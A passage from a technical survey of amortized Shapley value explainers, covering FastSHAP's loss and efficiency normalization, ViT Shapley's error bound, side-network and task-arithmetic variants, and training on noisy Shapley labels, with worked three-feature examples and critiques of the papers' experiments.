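Nothing in an ordinary network makes its outputs sum to the required total. Jethani and colleagues fix this with efficiency normalization, an operation they take from Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo (1998), in *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games*. It divides the missing amount equally among the features:

$$\hat\phi_i^{\,\text{eff}} = \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{d}\Bigl(v(D) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{j \in D}\hat\phi_j\Bigr).$$

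The output (0.35, 0.10, 0) sums to 0.45, which is 0.15 short of the required 0.6, so normalization adds 0.05 to each value, giving (0.40, 0.15, 0.05). The squared distance from the true values falls from 0.0125 to 0.005. Normalization never increases this distance, because the vectors that satisfy efficiency form a plane containing the true values, and normalization moves the output to the nearest point of that plane. By Pythagoras' theorem, the old squared distance equals the new one plus the squared length of the move, which here is 0.0125 = 0.005 + 0.0075.

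The guarantee covers the total error, but the estimate for an individual feature can get worse. Feature 3 never changes the prediction, and the network correctly gave it zero, but normalization raises it to 0.05. Normalization subtracts the average error from every feature's error, so it helps most when the network is too low or too high on all features at once. If the errors are unrelated, it removes only about $1/d$ of the squared error, or roughly 1% with 96 features.

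Normalization also needs two model evaluations, $v(D)$ and $v(\emptyset)$, in addition to the explainer's forward pass. This is little computation compared with sampling. With a masked surrogate, each explanation usually needs only one extra evaluation, because the fully masked input is the same for every $x$ and its prediction can be stored.

The alternative is to leave the outputs as they are and add a penalty to the loss, equal to $\gamma > 0$ times the squared efficiency gap. The attributions then satisfy efficiency only approximately. In the three-feature game, the best attributions sum to 0.48 without the penalty and to about 0.51 with $\gamma = 0.1$. The gap approaches zero as $\gamma$ goes to infinity, but Jethani and colleagues point out that very large values make gradient-based training ineffective.

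The FastSHAP paper compares the options on census data with 12 features and bankruptcy data with 96. The table gives the mean Euclidean distance between the network's attributions and reference values computed by running KernelSHAP until it converged.

| Normalization | Penalty | Census | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training and afterwards | none | 0.0229 | 0.0295 |
| During training and afterwards | $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.0261 | 0.0320 |
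| Only afterwards | none | 0.0406 | 0.0407 |
| Only afterwards | $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.0452 | 0.0473 |
| Never | none | 0.0501 | 0.0408 |
| Never | $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.0513 | 0.0474 |

The penalty increased the distance in all six comparisons, though these used a single value of $\gamma$. Normalizing only after training helped on the census data but had almost no effect on the bankruptcy data, as expected with so many features. Normalizing during training as well reduced the error by a further 44% on the census data and 28% on the bankruptcy data.

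Normalizing during training matters a lot, even though a perfectly trained network would not need it. For any game, dropping the constraint shifts every attribution by the same amount. For example, adding 0.04 to each of (0.36, 0.16, −0.04) gives the exact Shapley values. Normalization likely matters because the loss weighs some errors much more than others. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023) show in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* that FastSHAP's loss equals a constant plus a weighted squared distance from the unconstrained fit. With the Shapley kernel and 12 features, an error that shifts all the attributions equally adds about 25 times as much loss as an equally large error that moves credit from one feature to another. For 96 features, the ratio is about 400. Without normalization, training therefore mostly corrects the total, which a user could fix afterwards with one subtraction. Normalizing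 during training means that shifting all the outputs equally has no effect on the loss, so training can only improve how the network divides the credit.

For images, Jethani and colleagues used neither normalization nor the penalty, and reported that the explanations were still good. Their image tests use only the ranking of the image regions, so the tests would not have revealed a uniform shift in the values. Someone who wants to read the values as shares of the prediction should still normalize them.

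Later methods have kept both the loss and the normalization. *GRAIL* (2026), a method for explaining time-series models, trains a network, GRAIL-FAST, on FastSHAP's loss and projects its outputs so that they always have the correct sum, a property known as efficiency. The network runs about a thousand times faster than the exact computation it replaces. On synthetic data with little signal, its explanations became less faithful to the model, although they still summed correctly. Efficiency is easy to enforce and is weak evidence that the individual attributions are right.

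### Reducing the noise in each update

In the example with only feature 1 visible, the update moved a correct attribution in the wrong direction. If updates vary too much from one subset to the next, training becomes slow or unstable. Jethani and colleagues reduce this variance in four ways.

FastSHAP averages each update over a batch of inputs, as almost all neural-network training does. It also computes the loss for all classes at once. This adds almost no computation, because the surrogate returns every class's probability in one pass and the explainer network returns a set of attributions for every class.

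Another way to reduce the variance is to draw many subsets for each input. Each additional subset requires another run of the surrogate, but not of the explainer network. Jethani and colleagues calculate that with $b$ inputs and $m$ subsets per input, the variance falls by a factor of $mb$. This overstates the reduction early in training, because drawing more subsets per input does not reduce the variance due to differences between inputs. The formula is right near the optimum, because the average update for each input is zero there.

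Finally, FastSHAP uses paired sampling, which follows every subset with its complement. The table of errors above shows why this helps. With the exact Shapley values, the error is −0.1 both for feature 1 alone and for features 2 and 3 together. An update from the first subset alone would lower the attribution of feature 1, so it would no longer be exact. An update from both would lower all three attributions equally, and normalization cancels an equal change. The other two pairs also have matching errors, so once the network has found the exact values for this game, paired updates don't change them.

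The errors match exactly in any game whose features interact at most in pairs. For such games, *Shapley Values* proves that paired sampling makes KernelSHAP exact. Most real models also have interactions among three or more features, so the errors cancel only partially. Covert and Lee proved that pairing reduces the variance of an unbiased version of KernelSHAP when the game satisfies a technical condition, and they measured a similar reduction for the ordinary version. The evidence for FastSHAP itself is experimental. On all four tabular data sets, pairing made the attributions more accurate for any given number of subsets above one, and drawing more subsets generally helped too.

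The final tabular explainers used paired sampling with 32 to 64 subsets per input, normalization throughout and no penalty. They were small networks, with two or three layers of 128 units.

With large models, memory can limit these measures. *Beyond Surface Alignment* tried FastSHAP as a baseline for text classification, with an explainer built on the pretrained language model BERT. The explainer and the target model both had to fit on the GPU, so each update could use only one input, with 32 subsets. Training was unstable. After an extensive search for settings, the explainer converged with a learning rate of one millionth, which took 30 passes through the data and three days on an A100 GPU.

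*Beyond Surface Alignment* argues that training with 32 subsets amounts to imitating KernelSHAP with 32 samples, which is unreliable. That would be true if each input kept the same 32 subsets throughout training, but FastSHAP's algorithm draws new ones every time, so 30 passes give each input 960 subsets. Drawing fewer subsets at once makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average or what the network eventually learns. Using a batch of one input probably contributed at least as much to the instability. Three days is still a long training time, and it suggests that FastSHAP's results with small tabular networks may not carry over easily to large language models.

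### Weighted Shapley values and the value of training data

The same loss can estimate other quantities with a different distribution of subsets or different players in the game. *FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) changes the distribution to learn weighted Shapley values. Ordinary Shapley values give every subset size the same total weight. Weighted ones have two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that favour a feature's contributions to small subsets ($\alpha > 1$) or large ones ($\beta > 1$), and setting both to 1 gives the ordinary values. *FW-Shapley* multiplies the Shapley kernel by the chosen weight for each subset size and otherwise trains much as FastSHAP does.

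Their regression only approximates the weighted values, and only when there are many more players than $\alpha$ or $\beta$, which they allow to go up to 16. The approximation seems avoidable. Let $p_k$ be the weight of a feature's contribution to one particular subset of size $k$. Weighting each subset of size $k$ in proportion to $p_{k-1} + p_k$ makes all the differences between features' values exact, by the swapping argument from the start of this section.

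The overall level of the values is still undetermined, and normalization cannot easily fix it. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) notes that among all values that average marginal contributions in this way, only the ordinary Shapley values satisfy efficiency. The correct sum of the weighted values is therefore unknown in advance. Not knowing the level matters little for ranking features, but it means the outputs cannot be read as shares of the prediction.

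Panda and colleagues contribute a least-squares loss for weighted Shapley values that can train a network without labels. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, these values had no least-squares form before. Faigle and Grabisch had already proved that every linear value, a class that includes weighted Shapley values, solves some least-squares problem. But Faigle and Grabisch's proof uses the value itself as the target of the fit, so it offers no way to train a network without labels.

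Panda and colleagues also applied their method to data valuation, where the players are training examples instead of features and the Shapley values measure how much each example contributed to the model. In principle, computing $v(S)$ requires training a new model on the examples in $S$. They avoid this by taking a vote among the nearest neighbours within $S$. On a data set of photographed house numbers, their network took about half an hour to train and 1.3 minutes to run for 26,000 test images, while KNN-Shapley, an established nearest-neighbour method, took 456 minutes. The two methods were about equally good at finding mislabelled training images.

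*Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) retrains the model on only the examples in $S$ and defines $v(S)$ as the probability that the retrained model gives to a particular class for one test image. The loss, the Shapley kernel and the normalization are the same as in FastSHAP. The explainer network takes a test image and returns one value for each training example, so adding examples to the training set would require training a new explainer.

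Retraining is so slow that Sun and colleagues limited the training set to 100 images. Even then, training the explainer took 39 minutes for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and 72 minutes for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They propose three cheaper variants:

- Stop each retraining after ten passes through the data, with a higher learning rate.
- Divide the training images into ten groups. To value the images in one group, treat each of the other groups as a single player, which leaves 19 players instead of 100.
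- Treat every group as a single player and divide its value equally among its images. This reduced the training time to about three minutes for digits and four for photographs.

To test the values, Sun and colleagues removed the training images that each method ranked highest for a given test image, retrained the model and measured its loss on that test image. A higher loss means the removed images mattered more. After they removed 10% of the digit images, the loss was 4.0 with the full method and 1.1 with the best earlier one. On photographs, the losses were 4.5 and 2.2.

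These comparisons give the new method an advantage. The earlier methods valued each training image by its effect on accuracy over the whole test set, so they could not adapt their rankings to the test image. Each class also had ten training images, which was 10% of the training set. A method could therefore do well at 10% removal by removing every training image of the test image's class, since the model would then have no example of the right answer. The variant that treats each group as a single player comes close to this rule, because it groups images by label and gives those in a group equal values. At this level of removal it scored higher than the full method, with 5.2 on digits and 6.9 on photographs. The test therefore provides little evidence that the explainer can distinguish between training images of the same class, which paying individual data providers would require.

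## Explainers for vision transformers: architecture and error bound

FastSHAP's loss works with any network that returns one number per feature. In ViT Shapley, Covert and colleagues use this loss to train one vision transformer to explain another. They also prove a bound on how far the explainer's attributions can be from the exact Shapley values, given its training loss.

### Turning a classifier into an explainer

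Most of the experiments use ViT-Base, a standard model with about 86 million parameters. Each of the 196 patches covers 16 × 16 pixels and counts as one feature. Alongside the patch tokens, the model processes an extra one, the class token, and predicts the class from its final state. A classifier has no use for the final patch tokens, but the explainer reads its attributions from them:

1. The backbone, a ViT-Base without its classification layer, processes the complete image.
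2. An additional self-attention block lets the tokens exchange information once more.
3. Three fully connected layers turn each patch token into one number per class. The explainer discards the result for the class token.
4. A tanh function squeezes the numbers into the range from −1 to 1, which made training more stable. The exact Shapley values of a probability always lie in this range.
5. Efficiency normalization corrects the total for each class.

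With ten classes, one pass returns 1,960 attributions. With 37 pet breeds, it returns 7,252.

Covert and colleagues considered initializing the backbone from the original classifier, the surrogate model, or a vision transformer pretrained on another task. The surrogate worked best, probably because it had already learned to recognize classes from a few visible patches. Training took 100 passes through the data, with 64 images per update. The surrogate and the explainer each needed their own GPU because memory was limited.

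Covert and colleagues compared several designs on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The U-Net in the last row is a convolutional network that outputs a map of the image. Lower losses are better.

| Explainer | Backbone during training | Extra attention block | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained ViT | frozen | no | 4.351 |
| Pretrained ViT | updated | no | 4.351 |
| Pretrained ViT | frozen | yes | 4.339 |
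| Pretrained ViT | updated | yes | 4.318 |
| ViT from scratch | updated | not specified | 4.341 |
| U-Net | updated | does not apply | 4.338 |

Covert and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning an existing model is important, but the table supports this only for the design with the extra attention block. Without the block, the pretrained explainers did slightly worse than the one trained from scratch, possibly because a classifier never uses its final patch tokens, so they may contain little useful information for attribution until another attention layer processes them. That would explain the frozen backbone's poor result, but an updated backbone could have learned to compensate, and it did no better. The comparison covers one data set and doesn't report variation across repeated runs, so the smaller gaps in the table may be noise.

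The method also worked with smaller and larger models. Covert and colleagues trained explainers for ViT-Tiny, ViT-Small and ViT-Large on the same photographs, giving each explainer the same architecture as the model it explained. In one test, they hid random sets of patches and correlated the change in the prediction with the sum of the hidden patches' attributions. For classes other than the true one, the average correlations were 0.64 for Tiny, 0.75 for Small, 0.67 for Base and 0.39 for Large. The best competing method at each size reached between 0.12 and 0.38.

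For the true class, ViT Shapley's lead was at most about 0.02. Hiding more patches usually lowers the true class's probability, so any method that gives every patch a positive score gets a high correlation for that class. The drop for ViT-Large may not mean that its explainer is worse, because the scores of most competing methods fell too, and even exact Shapley values would not reach 1 when patches interact. Only a comparison with reference values could show whether the explainer is worse, and Covert and colleagues made one only for ViT-Base.

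### How the training loss limits the error

The theorem rests on how fast the loss rises as the attributions move away from the exact values. Fix one image and one class. Let $\phi$ be the exact Shapley values and $\phi + \delta$ the explainer's output, so $\delta$ is its error. Because both satisfy efficiency, the entries of $\delta$ sum to zero. On a subset $S$, the exact values leave some residual $r_S$, since they cannot reproduce interactions. The explainer's loss is therefore

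$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\bigl(r_S - \textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i\bigr)^2\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}_S[r_S^2] \;-\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[r_S\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i\Bigr] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The first term is the loss of the exact values $\phi$, which is the lowest possible for attributions with the correct total. The middle term is zero because otherwise a small step from $\phi$ along $\delta$ or $-\delta$ would lower the loss further while keeping the total correct.

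The last term depends on how often the Shapley kernel shows patches together. Each patch is visible in half of the draws. Two given patches are both visible with probability $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2H_{d-1}}$, where $H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}$ is a harmonic number. Expanding the square and using the fact that the errors sum to zero leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i\bigr)^2\Bigr] = \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2H_{d-1}}.$$

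The harmonic number determines how often the kernel separates two given patches by choosing a subset that shows only one of them. This happens with probability $1/H_{d-1}$, which is 17% for 196 patches. Subsets that show both patches or neither don't help determine how to divide credit between them, because the sum is the same however the credit is divided. With more features, the kernel separates each pair less often, so the loss is less sensitive to misplaced credit.

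Covert and colleagues state the result as strong convexity of the loss for one input, with constant $\mu = 1/H_{d-1}$. This means that the loss exceeds its minimum by at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}$ times the squared distance from the minimizer. With normalized outputs, it exceeds the minimum by exactly this amount. In the three-feature game, the attributions (0.40, 0.15, 0.05) have a squared error of 0.005, and $2H_2 = 3$, so their loss should exceed the minimum of 0.0067 by $0.005/3 \approx 0.0017$. Their actual loss is 0.0083, which matches up to rounding.

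Averaging over images and classes, the mean squared error equals $2H_{d-1}$ times the excess loss, $\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^*$, where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values. An average is never larger than the square root of the average square (a case of Jensen's inequality), which gives the theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\|\hat\phi - \phi\|\bigr] \le \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\bigl(\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^*\bigr)}.$$

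For 196 patches, $H_{195}$ is about 5.85, so an excess loss of 0.0001 limits the average error to $\sqrt{11.7 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.034$. Suppose the full image raises the class probability by 0.8 and every patch contributes equally. Each patch receives about 0.004, and the whole vector has length $0.8/\sqrt{196} \approx 0.057$. An error of 0.034 would be 60% of that length. If the same 0.8 were split equally among only 20 patches, the vector would have length 0.18 and the error would be 19% of it.

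An excess loss of 0.0001 means that the explainer's errors typically shift its sums over visible patches by only one percentage point of probability. The relative errors can still be large when the credit is divided among nearly 200 patches. Reducing the error to a tenth of the size of the evenly spread vector would require an excess loss of about 0.000003.

The theorem bounds the average error across images, so the error on a single image can be much larger. An excess loss of 0.0001 is compatible with perfect attributions for 99 out of 100 images and an error of 0.34 on the remaining one.

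### Why nobody can read the error off the loss

One can estimate $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ on held-out images by sampling subsets, and Covert and colleagues describe how to add a margin for the sampling noise. The obstacle is that the minimum, $\mathcal{L}^*$, is unknown. Calculating it directly requires the exact Shapley values, which would be enough to measure the error without the theorem.

Setting $\mathcal{L}^*$ to zero gives a valid limit on the error, but one that is usually too loose to be useful. If the measured loss were 0.01, the limit would be 0.34, six times the length of the evenly spread vector. The true error might still be close to zero, since most of that loss could come from interactions that no attributions can fit. Covert and colleagues call the bound unappealing as an evaluation metric and use it to justify the training loss and to choose between explainers.

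For that second purpose, the theory gives the size of the difference between explainers as well as their ranking. Subtracting the losses of two normalized explainers on the same data cancels the unknown minimum, so the difference times $2H_{d-1}$ is exactly the difference in their mean squared errors. This could have shown how much accuracy fine-tuning gained in the ablation, where the best explainer's loss was 0.023 lower than that of the explainer trained from scratch. However, the reported losses are too large to be plain squared errors in probability. An explainer that divided the total equally among the patches would have a loss of at most 1 per class, or 2 summed over all classes, yet every entry in the table is above 4.3. The losses must include a scaling factor, which the paper does not give.

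Panda and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for weighted Shapley values, with a constant that depends on $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the number of features. Their proof also requires the attributions to have a fixed total, which isn't known in advance for weighted values.

### The convolutional explainer

Jethani and colleagues had earlier used a convolutional network to explain image classifiers. Both the explainer and the target models were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. They removed the explainer's layers after the fourth convolutional block, which outputs a 14 × 14 grid of feature vectors. A 1 × 1 convolution then applies the same linear function to each vector to produce one value per class. The resulting 14 × 14 grid for each class has one value for each 16 × 16 square of pixels, as in ViT Shapley.

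This head has one linear layer, whereas ViT Shapley's has an attention block and three fully connected layers. It also omits efficiency normalization, so the theorem doesn't apply to the explainer. Without that normalization, wrong attributions can have a lower loss than the exact Shapley values, as in the three-feature game, and the bound would then be the square root of a negative number.

The ablation does not show whether convolutional or transformer explainers are better. Its U-Net did about as well as the transformer trained from scratch, but Covert and colleagues did not test a pretrained convolutional explainer like FastSHAP's against their own.

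### Side networks on a frozen backbone

ViT Shapley needs two full-sized networks besides the target model, a surrogate and an explainer, and it updates all the weights of both. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) reduces this with a method called AutoGnothi. It freezes the target model and trains a narrow transformer alongside it, with as many layers as the target but, for ViT-Base on ImageNette, only 96 numbers per token instead of 768. At each layer, a small linear map shrinks the target model's tokens and feeds them to the side network. (The printed formula gives each side layer only these tokens, which would leave all but the last layer without effect. In ladder side-tuning, the technique AutoGnothi adapts, each side layer also receives the output of the one before.)

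Training has the usual two stages. First, a side network learns to act as the surrogate, with the target model processing masked images through attention masking. Then a copy of this side network, with a new output head, learns to predict Shapley values using the FastSHAP loss with normalization. The target model's weights never change, so its predictions stay the same, and one pass through it can be used for both the prediction and the explanation.

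For ViT-Base, the explainer's trainable parameters fall from 105 million to 2.4 million, and the stated training memory falls 77%, from 1,600 to 367 megabytes. The memory figures are calculations for a batch of one image. They almost exactly match 16 bytes for each trainable parameter (its weight, its gradient and two running averages for the optimizer) and 4 bytes for each frozen one, which leaves only about 2 megabytes for everything else. Real training also stores intermediate results for every image in the batch, and these often take more memory than the parameters. Side-tuning should reduce that memory too, because no gradients pass through the frozen model, but the 77% doesn't include this saving. The saving in computation is smaller than the parameter count suggests, since every masked image still runs through the whole target model.

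*Gnothi Seauton* repeats the error bound and presents it as a guarantee that a side network can match a fully trained explainer, but the bound does not show this. It limits any network's error in terms of its excess loss, whatever the architecture, and does not establish how low a loss a narrow network can reach. The paper's theorem about the surrogate is wrong because it implies that the surrogate's loss shrinks to zero with enough training, when even a perfect surrogate has a positive loss if the hidden patches affect the prediction.

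The experimental case is also weaker than it looks. *Gnothi Seauton* never compares the attributions with reference Shapley values. On a test that deletes the highest-ranked patches first, where lower scores are better, AutoGnothi scored 0.795 for ViT-Base and a retrained ViT Shapley scored 0.812. Covert and colleagues had reported 0.691 for the original ViT Shapley on the same data set. The two papers used different surrogates, so their scores may not be strictly comparable. But the retrained version used two images per update instead of 64 and a tenth of the peak learning rate, so it may have been undertrained. The tests also don't settle how wide the side network should be, because shrinking it to 24 numbers per token made the deletion score much better and the score for inserting patches worse.

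The side network seems to work better than the simplest way of saving memory, which is to freeze the backbone and train only ViT Shapley's output head. The frozen-backbone version did worse on both tests in *Gnothi Seauton*, and frozen backbones also had higher loss in Covert and colleagues' ablation. A side network can use features from every layer of the target model, whereas an output head receives only those from the last layer.

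### Transferring an explainer by adding weights

Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, try to avoid training a new explainer for each data set. They start from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and fine-tune it on ImageNet twice, once only to classify and once to classify and produce attributions. Subtracting the first set of weights from the second gives what they call an explainability vector. Adding this vector to a CLIP classifier fine-tuned on other images lets that classifier produce attributions without further training. On ten target data sets, adding the vector improved the explanations and largely preserved classification accuracy.

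CLIP classifies an image by comparing its class token with the text embedding of each class name. Yoshikawa and colleagues compute each patch's attribution by comparing its token with the same embeddings, so the architecture needs no new output layers. They found that a separate attribution head was no better, although ViT Shapley had benefited from its extra attention block.

However, the outputs are not Shapley values in the usual sense, even when the network trains on Shapley estimates. The loss first rescales the labels and predictions to mean zero and standard deviation one. This makes (0.4, 0.2, 0) and (0.04, 0.02, 0) identical, so the network never learns whether the patches together raised the probability by 0.6 or by 0.06. Efficiency normalization could restore the correct total, but it adds the same amount to every patch, so it cannot recover the size of the differences between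 them.

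## Training on noisy Shapley estimates

FastSHAP uses a special loss function because exact Shapley labels take too many model evaluations to compute. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert and colleagues keep the ordinary squared-error loss and use approximate labels instead. They run a sampling estimator briefly on each training input, store the result and fit the explainer network to it. Once the labels are stored, training needs no further runs of the target model. Each label may be far from the true Shapley values, but the network can still learn those values if the labels are right on average.

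### Why the noise cancels

Write $\phi$ for an input's true Shapley values, $\tilde\phi$ for its noisy label and $\hat\phi$ for the network's output. The expected loss on that input is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\phi-\tilde\phi\|^2 = \|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2 + 2(\hat\phi-\phi)\cdot(\phi-\mathbb{E}[\tilde\phi]) + \mathbb{E}\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|^2 .$$

If the labels are unbiased, $\mathbb{E}[\tilde\phi]=\phi$ and the middle term is zero. The last term is then the variance of the labels, which does not depend on the network. Minimizing the loss on noisy labels therefore minimizes the error against the true values.

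In the three-feature game, permutation sampling with one random ordering gives the label (0.3, 0.3, 0) if feature 1 comes before feature 2 and (0.5, 0.1, 0) otherwise. The exact Shapley values are (0.4, 0.2, 0), so each label is off by 0.1 on two features and the total variance is 0.02. A network that returns the exact values has an expected loss of 0.02, the lowest possible. By comparison, the output (0.35, 0.2, 0.02) has a loss of 0.0129 against the first label and 0.0329 against the second. The average, 0.0229, exceeds the minimum by 0.0029, which is the squared distance from the exact values. Averaging $m$ independent orderings per label lowers the minimum expected loss to $0.02/m$ but doesn't change which output achieves it.

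This argument applies to the expected loss, but in practice each training input has one stored label. A large network could memorize the label (0.3, 0.3, 0) and reach a training loss of zero while its true error stayed at 0.02. Training works to the extent that similar inputs have similar Shapley values but independent noise, because a smooth function then cannot fit all the noise. Covert and colleagues also guard against memorization by choosing the network with the lowest loss on held-out images, whose labels are sampled separately.

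Unbiased labels have another use. FastSHAP's loss doesn't reveal the explainer's error, but two independent labels for each held-out input give a direct estimate of it:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi-\tilde\phi_1)\cdot(\hat\phi-\tilde\phi_2)\bigr] = \|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2 .$$

For the output (0.35, 0.2, 0.02), the four equally likely pairs of labels give 0.0129, 0.0329, −0.0171 and −0.0171, which average 0.0029. The average of this product over enough held-out inputs estimates the mean squared error of any explainer network, however it was trained. Covert and colleagues evaluated their networks in the more usual way, against reference values for 100 images, each computed from a million KernelSHAP samples.

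### Bias and variance

Removing one feature at a time from the full input of the three-feature game gives the label (0.5, 0.3, 0). Its squared distance from the true values is 0.02, the same as for a label from a single random ordering. But the error is the same every time, so a network trained on such labels converges to (0.5, 0.3, 0) no matter how many inputs it is trained on.

Covert and colleagues express the difference as a two-sided bound. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network's mean squared error against the true values and $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}$ its loss on the noisy labels. $N$ is the variance of the labels, and $B$ is the mean squared distance between the average label and the true values. Then

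$$\Bigl(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{L}}-N}-\sqrt{B}\Bigr)^2 \;\le\; \mathcal{L} \;\le\; \Bigl(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{L}}-N}+\sqrt{B}\Bigr)^2 .$$

This follows from the triangle inequality, since the network is a distance $\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{L}}-N}$ from the average labels, which are a distance $\sqrt{B}$ from the true values. Without bias, both sides equal $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}-N$. With bias, a network that reaches the lowest possible loss still has an error of $B$, because it predicts the average labels instead of the true values.

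Variance does not change what the network learns, but it slows the learning. Covert and colleagues prove this for a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent, with a new random input at each of $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(\bar\theta_T)\bigr]-N \;\le\; \frac{4\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_p)\bigl(N_q+4\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_q)D^2\bigr)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_p)\,(T+1)} .$$

Here $\bar\theta_T$ is a weighted average of the parameters over training, and $D$ limits their size. The matrix $\Sigma_p$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the inputs, and $\Sigma_q$ is the same average with more weight on large inputs. $N_q$ is the label variance, again with more weight on large inputs, and $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The theorem assumes that the average label is a linear function of the input.

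The bound falls in proportion to $1/T$ however noisy the labels are, but noisier labels need more steps to reach the same bound. The $D^2$ term remains even when the labels are exact, so once $N_q$ is much smaller than that term, more precise labels hardly speed up training. Covert and colleagues expect the same general pattern for neural networks, though the theorem does not cover them.

### Tests on ImageNette

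Covert and colleagues tested the method on ImageNette, a ten-class photograph dataset with 9,469 training images, and divided each image into 196 patches. The explainer had the same design as in ViT Shapley and started from the weights of the classifier, which they had fine-tuned with random masking.

The noisiest KernelSHAP labels used 512 subsets per image, which is very few for 196 features. A network trained on them made predictions much closer to the reference values than the labels were, and about as accurate as KernelSHAP with tens of thousands of samples. More precise labels improved the predictions further, and the predictions were more accurate than the labels at every sample size. Results were similar with permutation sampling. They were also similar on images outside the training set, so the network had not just smoothed the labels it was given.

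KernelSHAP is slightly biased, but not enough to matter here. Covert and Lee found that variance accounts for nearly all of its error.

### Why SGD-Shapley labels failed

SGD-Shapley solves the same regression as KernelSHAP by gradient descent. It starts from a guess and adjusts it slightly each time it samples some subsets. If it stops early, the estimate is biased toward the starting guess. Chen and colleagues measured this bias on a data set with ten features. With 500 samples, squared bias made up about half of SGD-Shapley's error, compared with less than 2% of KernelSHAP's. With 100,000 samples, the bias had almost disappeared.

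On ImageNette, Covert and colleagues tuned SGD-Shapley carefully, and it often had the lowest squared error of the three estimators. But it produced the worst training labels, so choosing an estimator by squared error alone would have been a mistake. The network trained on them made predictions that were less accurate than the labels themselves on all four measures: squared error, two kinds of correlation and how often the signs agreed.

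Covert and colleagues attribute the failure to bias, but their theory implies that bias cannot be the whole explanation. A label's expected squared error is $B+N$, where $B$ comes from bias and $N$ from noise. A network that predicts the expected label exactly has an error of only $B$, so it would be at least as accurate as its labels. For the trained network's predictions to be worse than the labels, its fitting errors must have outweighed the noise it removed.

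This could easily happen if the SGD-Shapley labels contained little noise. Covert and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0005. If the updates follow the plain gradient of the squared error, 512 of them at that rate move the estimates only about 4% of the way from the starting guess to the exact values for 196 patches. Estimates this close to a common starting point would vary little, so training would have almost no noise to average out.

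Not all iterative estimators are this biased. The estimator in *SIM-Shapley* (2025) keeps a running average of regression estimates. Its bias was negligible in experiments, so it is a more plausible source of training labels.

### Comparison with FastSHAP

Covert and colleagues also trained the same transformer with FastSHAP's loss, using 32 subsets per image at each step for up to 100 passes through the data. They compared it with networks trained on permutation labels of five different precisions, counting the computation for both the labels and the training. The two methods had similar errors when given the same total computation, and both were far more accurate than running KernelSHAP separately on each image. FastSHAP was slightly better at the largest amount of computation.

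The similarity is unsurprising because, when the outputs are normalized, FastSHAP's excess loss is the squared error times a constant, which does not change which network is best. Covert and colleagues' comparison with 196 patches shows no disadvantage for FastSHAP's loss, although they worry that it may become less effective with many features. FastSHAP's small lead at the largest budget may come from drawing new subsets throughout training, whereas stored labels keep the same noise on every pass.

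The choice between the methods therefore depends mostly on convenience. Stored labels can come from any unbiased estimator, and different machines can compute them in advance. The explainer then doesn't have to share the GPU with the target model during training, which matters when the target model is large. The text explainer in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, for example, trains on stored labels that each average 25 orderings, the most stable of the estimates compared. FastSHAP is more convenient when the surrogate is small and evaluating new subsets takes little computation.

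### Weaker results for Banzhaf values and LIME

Shapley values are unusually well suited to training on noisy estimates. Covert and colleagues also tried Banzhaf values, which average a feature's contributions over all subsets with equal weight, and the coefficients of LIME's local linear model. For both, the network's predictions had lower squared error than the labels but correlated less well with the reference values.

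Most images have tiny Banzhaf values, and a few have large ones. This is because most subsets of an image's 196 patches contain about half of them, and hiding a few more often doesn't change a prediction that is already confident. Squared error depends mainly on the few images with large values, so a network can score well by fitting those and predicting almost zero for the rest. Shapley values avoid this problem because efficiency fixes their total, which is more consistent across images.

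Covert and colleagues tried rescaling every label to length one. For Banzhaf values, the network's predictions then had higher correlations than the labels did, but the squared error became worse. For LIME, the correlations improved modestly, mainly when the labels were noisier. Rescaling also introduces bias, because it divides each label by a length that includes the noise. In the three-feature game, the labels (0.3, 0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.1, 0) become (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.98, 0.20, 0), whose average is (0.84, 0.45, 0). The true values rescale to (0.89, 0.45, 0), so the network would learn to give feature 1 too little credit relative to feature 2.

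### SimSHAP: a label from every subset

Zhang and colleagues' SimSHAP also trains on noisy labels, but generates new ones at every step. It builds on their observation that several sampling estimators share one form. Each multiplies the values $v(S)$ of the sampled subsets by fixed coefficients, averages the products and then applies a linear transformation. For an estimator based on marginal contributions, the coefficient is 1 if the feature is in the subset and −1 if it is not, and the estimator needs no transformation. For least squares, the coefficients are 1 and 0 instead, and the transformation subtracts the same amount from every attribution so that they satisfy efficiency.

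This description fits KernelSHAP only loosely. The unbiased version that Covert and Lee studied uses a fixed transformation, but the ordinary version recomputes the transformation from the subsets it samples. Covert and Lee found that the ordinary version has much lower variance and virtually no bias, so the unified form leaves out a useful step.

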